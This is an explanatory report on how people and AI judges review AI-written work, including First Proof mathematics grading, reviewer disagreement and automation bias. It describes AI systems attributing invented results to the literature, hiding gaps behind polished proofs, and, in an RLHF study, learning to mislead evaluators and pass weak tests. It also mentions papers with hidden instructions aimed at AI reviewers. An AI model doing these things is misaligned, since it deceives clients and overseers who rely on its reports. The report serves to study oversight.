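| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The editors' summaries describe a few disagreements between referees. One referee rated ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The referees also debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 or ask for major revisions. It relied on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature, but the literature contains no such result. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that one would take substantial work. The editors chose the harsher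 grade in both cases. One referee also placed ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 between major revisions and rejection, though all three referees eventually recommended major revisions.

The summaries do not mention any solution that one referee passed and another failed. That agreement is impressive for such difficult work, but several things made it easier. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions admitted to being incomplete, and two others tried to prove false statements. The referees could compare each solution with a human proof, which a client with a new question does not have. They also worked in the same building and could discuss the mathematics. Scientific American still gave the number of solved problems as "six to seven", because some answers were close to what it called a "somewhat murky threshold" between minor and major flaws.

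A solution could pass even if the referees disliked it. They agreed that the UCLA harness's solution to Problem 7 would not meet publication standards, since it was far too long and didn't define an important term, but it passed because its argument was correct. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this, but under the editors' rule the solution needed only minor revisions. A client can rely on these passes to know whether a theorem is true, but would also need to read the referees' comments before publishing the proof.

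### The missing hard step

Referees repeatedly found that solutions covered the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and then hurried past the most difficult step. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that the answers had an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail where the work was hardest. One solution to Problem 9 stopped to justify a step with the words "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". (That solution was correct.)

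ChatGPT's rejected solution to Problem 8 was clear for most of its length, but the crucial step was one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant books and papers. Its solution to Problem 4 attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, and deduced the required result from it in a few lines. Guth's paper does not contain that theorem, which was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove.

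These faults are easy to describe once found, but others are subtler. Problem 5 is whether an equation driven by random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. ChatGPT's solution needed a property to hold at every point, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only at *almost* every point, which leaves room for exceptions. ChatGPT had itself described the stronger property as the "key point". Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error, although all three referees recommended rejection.

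Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this failing by omission in *RMA*, a paper on AI agents for mathematical research. The proof reads as finished even though a required part is still open. Reviewers often save time by checking a sample of steps, but a sample can easily miss this kind of gap. If one step in a 40-step proof lacks its justification, a reader who checks ten steps at random has only a 25% chance of picking it, and will usually come away with a good impression of the proof. A specialist who already knows where the difficulty lies can check there first.

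Correct proofs can also be slow to check. All three referees found the UCLA harness's solution to Problem 6 correct, but one warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was quite difficult to check line by line. Mohammed Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### Separate scores for separate questions

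The editors' rule had combined several questions into one grade. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that journals have always done something similar, because an editor who sends a mathematics paper to referees implicitly asks them five questions at once. One of the five is whether the paper is correct, which is the question most people associate with refereeing and the one referees are least able to settle for a long proof.

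For the third batch, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, about 30 referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (whether a solution credits earlier work), again without knowing which system had written each solution (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The correctness score runs from −1 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

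ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten new problems. In June it had solved six of the nine problems it answered, and the technical failure had kept it from answering the tenth. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, a harness called MerLean four, and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which ran on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

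The separate scores reveal weaknesses that a single grade would have hidden. First Proof (2026) reports that referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, even though nearly all were correct.

Jiang and colleagues point out another change. A wrong proof could now score below zero, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored exactly zero, so the test took account of the burden of reading bad proofs. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system whose proof has a probability q of being correct can expect

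q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

from submitting it. Submitting is worthwhile only if q is above one half. Siege withheld answers to five problems, so three of the five solutions it did submit were correct. The headline count of solved problems gives it no credit for this restraint, because a blank page and a wrong proof both count as unsolved.

### Agreement when there is no proof

Experts agree less when they must judge whether work is good as well as whether it is correct. In the largest experiment on this question, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 882 papers, about a tenth of the 2021 submissions, to two independent committees. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers.

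The committees rejected most submissions, so most of their 77% agreement came from rejecting the same papers. If each committee accepts 23 of 100 papers, close to the actual rate, and they disagree on 23, they accept only 11 or 12 of the same papers. Each therefore rejects about half of the papers the other accepts. They would agree on about 65% of papers by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.35. Beygelzimer and colleagues likewise concluded that repeating the review process would change about half of the list of accepted papers.

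The conference had run a smaller version in 2014. Its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, later followed up on the papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but correlated positively among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that a client can trust an expert panel more to screen out weak reports than to pick the best of several strong ones.

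GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, covers everyday professional work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Experienced professionals compared two pieces of work on the same task, without knowing which came from an AI and which from a human expert, and picked the better one or called a tie. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time. Two people who picked a winner at random each time would agree half the time, so the experts had some shared sense of quality, but a limited one.

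Asking experts for one verdict on a long, mixed document may cause some of their disagreement, but they can instead judge each statement separately. In *Kosmos* (2025), Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues report that scientists evaluated 102 statements from reports by the AI system Kosmos and found 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 57.9% for statements that combined results into an interpretation, which are often the ones a client cares about most.

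*HERA* (2026) assessed an autonomous agent that measures quantum devices, and its results show how much a verdict can depend on who is judging. Two experts separately graded the agent's claims, which were split into smaller items. They agreed on 64.8% of the 145 items that both ruled on (kappa 0.383), while the researchers had predicted at least 70%.

The 64.8% figure excludes items that either expert called unverifiable, and the experts often disagreed about which items those were. The first expert called 24 items unverifiable and the second called 51, but only eight items were on both lists. The first expert had marked 32 of the second's 51 as correct. If the 67 items that at least one expert called unverifiable are added to the other 145, and the eight shared ones count as agreement, the experts agreed on 102 of 212 items, or 48%.

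The disagreements were unevenly spread across sessions. One session, in which the agent ran on Claude Fable 5 with a reduced set of reference material, accounted for only 26 of the 145 items but 15 of the 51 disagreements. On one claim from that session, the first expert ruled three items wrong and commented that the "fits are terrible", meaning that the curves did not follow the data well. Yet both experts scored every session with the full reference material higher than either session with the reduced set. Experts who often disagree about single statements can still agree about which of two setups works better, because some of their differences cancel out in an average. Averaging does not help a client who has to decide whether to rely on a single statement.

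### Missed errors, different standards and different tastes

Two experts may disagree because one missed an error, because they noticed the same things but held the work to different standards, or because they prefer different kinds of work. A percentage of agreement doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, but the experts' written reasons often do. Feng and colleagues learned that their seven experts were applying different standards only when they read the experts' explanations.

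If the problem is a missed error, more reviewers can help a great deal, provided that they share what they find. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw and each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of spotting it. With three reviewers, the chance that at least one spots it is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

If the client goes by a majority vote, however, two of the three must spot the flaw before the proof fails. The chance of that is

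3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%

which is worse than relying on one reviewer. Two people who overlooked a flaw should not be able to outvote the person who found it. The client can show them the objection and ask whether it holds, which usually takes much less work than finding it did.

Reviewers also report faults that are not there. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a check on complaints that a paper leaves something out. To refute such a complaint, a checker must quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program must confirm that they appear there. To uphold it, the checker must list at least three terms it searched for. This check can settle whether a paper explains how its authors chose a number, but not whether a step in a proof follows from the one before.

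Training, especially in the exact subject, makes each reviewer more likely to spot an error. A rubric helps if it directs reviewers to likely weak points, for example by asking them to name the hardest step and say where the author justifies it. But it may also draw their attention away from faults it doesn't list.

Adding reviewers does much less to resolve disagreement caused by different standards. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two policies for grading proofs. One requires a rigorous olympiad solution and treats leaving out a nontrivial argument that the proof needs as a substantial fault. The other accepts expert-level sketches, so the same omission can be minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it. Two careful reviewers could therefore read a proof the same way and still give it opposite verdicts. If half of all experts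 hold each standard, a panel of 100 will be about as divided as a panel of two, though the client will learn that the division exists.

The obvious remedies here are a clear rule and some practice in applying it. The First Proof editors gave referees a common boundary by asking whether anybody would need to review the correction, but let them judge each proof for themselves. QEDBENCH uses a finer scale, on which a fundamental logical failure earns 0.25 and a flaw in exposition earns 0.9. Its graders must also give full credit to a complete proof that uses a different approach from the reference solution. But reviewers can apply a rule consistently and still give the client the wrong answer. For example, the passes given despite uncredited copying would be wrong for a client who planned to publish.

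Disagreements over taste are harder to remove, because they can arise even when neither reviewer is mistaken or unclear about the rules. At NeurIPS 2021, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution before they saw the reviews. Co-authors ranking the same pair of joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, though few people could have known the papers better. In First Proof's second batch, some referees thought ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 7 was closest to how a mathematician would write, while others favoured ChatGPT's.

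A larger panel gives a steadier estimate of experts' average taste, which is more useful to a conference or a publisher with many readers than to a client with one particular purpose. A rubric can produce agreement by fixing the weights, say 70% for accuracy and 30% for presentation, but then whoever chose the weights has decided for everyone how much each matters. For the report comparing Microsoft and Alphabet, the client could tell the reviewers beforehand whether speed or steadiness of growth matters more. If the client doesn't know yet, two reports that each argue for a different reading may be more useful than a single score.

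## What weakens human review of AI work

The First Proof referees were specialists who had two days set aside and a human proof to compare with each solution. A manager who receives six agent reports in one morning has none of these advantages. Reviewers usually have too much to read, and what they read is often persuasive even when it is wrong. They also get tired and may know less about the subject than the work requires.

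### More work than anyone can read

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week just to read what their agents wrote. Employees now spend some of their time on what the company calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to track them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions.

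Agents also spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm, but the risk is that people trying to keep agents busy will approve work faster than they can read it.

Some software teams seem to have reached that point. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) summarises data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review time grew more than fivefold, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better. Faros sells products to companies with this problem, and the teams may have changed in other ways over the same period. Still, Osmani finds the rise in unreviewed merges hard to dismiss,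 because nobody decided to stop reviewing.

Review quickly loses value when some of the work is accepted unread. The reviewer in the earlier example accepts 90% of good reports and 30% of bad ones. If 60 of 100 reports are good and the reviewer reads them all, 82% of the accepted reports are good. If the reviewer has time to read only 25, chosen at random, and the other 75 are accepted unread, the client ends up with 58.5 good reports and 33 bad ones on average. Only 64% of the accepted reports are then good, barely more than the 60% with no review.

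In the economic model of this shortage in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. Agents can therefore do more and more work that people cannot afford to check, and checking capacity, rather than intelligence, limits how much of the output is worth having. The table shows the model's four kinds of work, with an invented example of each.

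| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": converting a file to another format | "Runaway Risk Zone": a long-range market analysis |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": repairing an antique chair | "Pure Tacit Zone": building trust within a divided team |

The model also explains why a firm might knowingly release unchecked work. Suppose that checking a report costs £500 and would prevent a 5% chance of a £20,000 loss. The expected loss is £1,000, so checking is worthwhile overall. But if customers would bear 80% of the loss, the firm's expected share is only £200, so it saves money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues suggest making firms liable for such losses, which would remove the incentive to skip the check.

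This is a theory, not a measurement, and it assumes that verification stays expensive. That assumption fails wherever a machine can check the work, such as a proof written in Lean. The assumption is more plausible for market analyses and literature reviews. Firms can use AI to check these too, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that produced the work.

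One remedy is to review work in smaller units. In 2006 the software company SmartBear studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco and advised reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. SmartBear sold review software and did not assign the size of changes at random, so the evidence is only suggestive. For a research report, the client could approve the question and the list of sources before the agent writes anything. The client could then correct a badly chosen definition in a few minutes, before forty pages depended on it.

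Splitting work into small units reduces the total reading only if it helps the client stop bad work early. It can also hide faults between the parts, such as two chapters that rely on incompatible assumptions, so somebody still has to read the whole. Osmani suggests varying the review effort according to what would happen if the code failed, how long it will be used and how many people need to understand it. A throwaway script may need almost no review.

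### Wrong answers that read well

Many language models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this training may reward the wrong one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because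 their reviewers tended to write a few simple tests themselves.

The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Reviewers didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

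| Task and reward | False accepts before training | False accepts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less, while the programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the reviewers' simple tests.

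ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique, questions how closely that paper's setup resembles normal training. It reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward models received none of the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward could depend only on how good an argument sounded. When the critics supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that it was gaming the reward.

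The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, but they dispute that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training. Wen told them that the information was limited deliberately, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. The paper did not mention this choice.

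The 24-point rise is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, but it is good evidence that readers accept far more wrong answers once a model has learned to argue well without learning to be right. Something similar could happen if clients rate reports without opening the sources, because their ratings, like the flawed reward, would then depend mainly on how the text sounds.

A reader can ask another AI to argue against a persuasive report. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also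 reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

These models are old, and current ones are probably much better critics, but they may also write more convincing false alarms. Wen and colleagues observe that most research on such help has not tested it on the subtle, misleading errors that reviewers most need help with. A critique is most useful when it points to a specific sentence, figure or line of code, because the reviewer can then check the objection instead of deciding which AI sounds more sensible.

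### Approval by habit

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", where after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones, approves 97%. So does a user who refuses 30 at random without reading any, but that user has about a three-in-four chance of approving all 10 dangerous requests. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

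Anthropic compared an AI classifier with the approvals of real developers before letting it decide on most requests by default. The classifier matched or outperformed the developers in internal attacks, outside penetration tests and an analysis of real sessions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic benefits when its product interrupts users less, and it compared the classifier with people clicking through prompts, not with attentive experts. But habitual clicking may be what a client gets from a "human in the loop". Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, also thinks such oversight fails quickly, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

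Even alert experts tend to defer to a machine, a habit known as automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect considerably, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

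Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI work behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. With the same miss rates, cutting an agent's error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce undetected errors from 3.5% of outputs to 0.3%. The client would still be better off with the improved agent, but the review would contribute less than its past record suggests.

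In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that human review weakens over time. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to step in when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent, easily skimmed work, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and later models learn to produce more work like it.

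Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on studies of many kinds of automation. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to read, while an agent asks for approval in the middle of a plan that the person must keep track of. This difference is real, but it does not show how large or lasting the loss of skill will be.

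Proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the agent's. Organisations can also watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. The most informative proposal is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds.

Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a set of reports, and a reviewer finds 14 of them along with 21 real errors. The reviewer seems to catch 14/20 = 70% of errors, so the estimated number of real errors is

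21 / 0.7 = 30

and about nine of them are still in the reports. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave between 3 and 25 real errors. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Misspelt names would make a reviewer look far better at spotting faulty reasoning than they are.

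Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. In later experiments with simulated baggage searches, Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. This may not hold for reading research reports, which is a much slower task. Mitchell and colleagues write that tests with planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors instead of real ones. Someone must also remove every planted error before delivery.

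### Work the client could not have done

People often delegate a task because they lack the skill to do it, and the same lack of skill makes it hard to judge the result. A shop owner who can't read German can't tell whether an agent has translated a contract's liability clause correctly.

Expertise may matter less than expected. In a study of Claude sessions over seven months, Anthropic found that people with more knowledge of the subject succeeded more often, but the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. However, the study counted a session as a success if the person achieved their goal and there was evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved code. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed their tests, so sessions counted as successes may still contain faults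 that an expert would notice.

Court filings show professionals failing to check AI work. In June 2023 a federal court in New York dealt with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had reached 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill.

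The count of 2,184 can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The list also omits fabrications that no one noticed or that no judge wrote about. Part of the growth may come from courts and opponents checking filings more closely. Not all the cases involve professionals. thenote.app's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* reports that more than 60% of documented American incidents involved people representing themselves. If that share also applies to Charlotin's list, fewer than 600 of the 1,492 American cases involved lawyers.

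Several hundred is still a striking number, because an invented case is one of the easiest errors to catch. A lawyer only has to look it up. People who had the skill and a professional duty to check the source did not open it, so these failures are not evidence that the work was too hard to review. Specialised legal research tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that search real documents before answering.

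One remedy is to require evidence that is easy to check. UNC Law Library mentions a recent change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. A client can demand more from an agent by requiring a link and the exact supporting passage for every important claim. A program can then confirm that the passage appears in the source, and the reader can judge whether it supports the claim.

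An experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues suggests that checked quotations can help people judge questions they could not answer themselves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read. The models could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. The gain came from the debate and the quotations together. Unlike a disputed forecast, each question had a right answer in a text that both models could read.

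Evidence can also give false reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Requiring citations may therefore make a bad report more persuasive if nobody opens the links.

Over a longer period, the supply of experts may shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, and agents are taking over those parts, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and 2026. Anthropic is a fast-growing AI company and may not be typical of the wider economy, and junior employees might learn to review in other ways, such as practising on work with known errors. But a shortage would take years to fix, because experts take years to train.

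### What reviewers still catch

Review is still useful despite these pressures. In Wen's experiment, reviewers with ten minutes and no reference solution still rejected 52% of the trained model's wrong programs, even though the model had learned to pass simple tests. METR's maintainers also found faults in code that had passed its tests.

A human reviewer can notice problems that nobody thought to write a test for, such as a market report that leaves out the largest competitor or a correct analysis that answers the wrong question. Osmani also points out that members of a team learn how their system works by reading one another's changes. If they let a program approve everything, they may not realize how little they understand the system until it breaks.

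## AI models as reviewers

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) found that each expert took tens of hours to grade a single financial research report. A language model acting as an AI judge can review the report in minutes at a small fraction of the cost. How far a client can trust the verdict depends on how the judge works and what question it has to answer.

### Four designs

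The simplest AI judge reads a report and gives it a single score, such as 1 to 10. The judge has no fixed standard for what a 7 means, so reports of quite different quality often get the same score. Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent on DeepResearchGym, a benchmark whose AI judge rates whole reports on qualities such as depth and breadth. The agent scored 99.98 out of 100 for breadth, so a broader report could hardly score higher.

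A second kind of judge reads two outputs and picks the better one. It needs no scoring scale, but the order of the outputs can affect its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of two similar answers. Newer models may do better, but the usual precaution is still to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Ranking ten reports by comparing every pair this way takes 45 comparisons and 90 runs. Because the comparisons only show which reports are better than others, the top-ranked report may still be bad.

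With a rubric, the judge marks a list of separate points and a formula combines the marks. This can change the result a great deal. Shi's agent scored 41 out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench II, where the judge checks detailed points drawn from expert reports, but it had averaged 94 on DeepResearchGym. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so the design of the judge may not explain the whole gap.

These three kinds of judge usually see only the text they are judging, so they can't check whether a cited page contains the figure attributed to it or whether a program runs. A fourth kind can open sources, run code or inspect files before it gives a verdict. For a research report, it might list the factual claims, fetch the source for each one, note which claims are supported, and then grade the report.

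Extra checking does not always produce better verdicts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges that run additional checks with three that only reason about the text. On RM-Bench, a test with pairs of answers of known quality, a judge that can run code got 83.7% right, and the best text-only judge got 73.9%. The other four judges with extra checks scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, lower than all three text-only judges. On JudgeBench, another test, the best text-only judge scored slightly higher than the one that can run code.

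Most of these judges used small models, and the tests supply fixed pairs of answers, so they only partly measure the value of seeking outside evidence. Opening the sources should matter more for a research report, where a fabricated figure can look like a real one. However, every extra step can introduce an error, such as when a search returns a weak source or the judge misreads a result.

A judge that reads outside material can also encounter text written to manipulate it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. A human reader would not see white text on a white page, but a language model receives it with the rest of the paper.

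### A rubric for a two-page report

Suppose the client who wanted the growth prospects of Microsoft and Alphabet compared asks for a two-page version. The client writes a rubric with five criteria, and an AI judge that can open sources scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The table shows invented scores for two reports.

| Point | Weight | What the judge must do | Report A | Report B |
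|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches its cited source | 3 | Open each source and find the figure | 0 | 1 |
| "Growth" means the same for both companies | 2 | Quote the definition and each use of it | 1 | 0 |
| The report covers each company's main businesses | 2 | Compare the report with the client's list | 1 | 1 |
| The report answers the best evidence against its conclusion | 2 | Name the evidence and quote the answer | 0.5 | 0 |
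| The report states what would change its conclusion | 1 | Quote the sentence | 1 | 1 |

The total for Report A is

(3 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (2 × 1) + (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 1) = 6

out of 10. Report B also gets 6, but the two reports need very different repairs. Report A has one wrong figure out of twelve, and correcting it would raise the total to 9. Report B compares Microsoft's growth in revenue with Alphabet's growth in profit, so its main comparison is meaningless and the agent would have to redo the analysis. A client who looks only at the totals would miss this. If the client made the first point a strict requirement, Report A would fail and Report B could pass, although Report A is much closer to being useful.

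Each point in this rubric covers one thing and requires the judge to give evidence the client can check. A point such as "the report is insightful" would leave each judge to decide what counts as insight, and two judges might decide differently. Haque and colleagues also recommend a short scale. They had judges rate each quality as poor, fair, good or excellent, because they expected both people and AI models to use four labels more consistently than a scale from 1 to 10.

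The rubric still depends on the client's choices. The weights make accuracy three times as important as stating what would change the conclusion, and another client might reasonably disagree. Someone who knows the companies has to supply the list of main businesses. If the agent sees the rubric beforehand, it can add a sentence about what would change its conclusion without considering the question.

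### Agreement with experts depends on the question

AI judges agree with people most often when the question is close to looking something up. In *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents analysed new releases of public data, such as monthly readings on El Niño, and wrote a report each time. An AI judge checked each report for a list of key points and rated its clarity, organisation and suitability. The judge agreed with human graders 94.5% of the time on the key points and 76% of the time on quality.

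Coverage is much harder to judge without such a list. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The participants compared pairs of literature reviews without knowing which came from a person and which from an AI system, and answered five questions about each pair. The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to an AI judge, the open model Qwen3-235B, and measured how often it agreed with a second AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

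| Which draft… | AI judge and experts agree | Two experts agree | Two AI judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| covers the literature more fully? | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| supports its claims better? | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| has the better structure? | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| suggests better research directions? | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| is more useful overall? | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

In the first column, the judge gets half credit whenever the experts had no preference. This pulls those figures towards 50%, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The low figures have different causes. Experts hardly agreed with each other about claim support or research directions, so the judge had no clear standard to match. They agreed strongly about coverage and overall usefulness, but the judge's agreement with them was more than 20 points lower than their agreement with each other. The two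 AI judges agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time on every question, so they probably share some of their mistakes.

The AI judge was also heavily biased against human writing. Zhao and colleagues turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Based on the experts' choices, human drafts were rated 1,669 and drafts by GPT-5.2, the best AI system, 1,449, so a human draft would beat a GPT-5.2 draft about 78% of the time. Based on the AI judge's choices, human drafts were rated 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Taken literally, those ratings mean that a human draft would win about once in 280,000 comparisons.

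Zhao and colleagues suspect that the judge overrated AI drafts because of their fluent style. They corrected much of the problem by showing the judge earlier expert verdicts on drafts with similar topics or structures, along with research gaps that human authors had identified. The correlation between the judge's overall ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. But the ranking covers only ten entries (nine AI systems and the human drafts), so a few changes of position can move the correlation a lot. The researchers also warn that a judge trained to match current experts may penalise useful but unconventional work.

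The choice of model matters too. Haque and colleagues had eight finance experts grade 32 AI-written reports on companies, and compared their grades with those of three AI judges given the same instructions. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 80.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 31.2%. These are older models and the sample is small, but a client who chose a judge without testing it could have picked any of the three.

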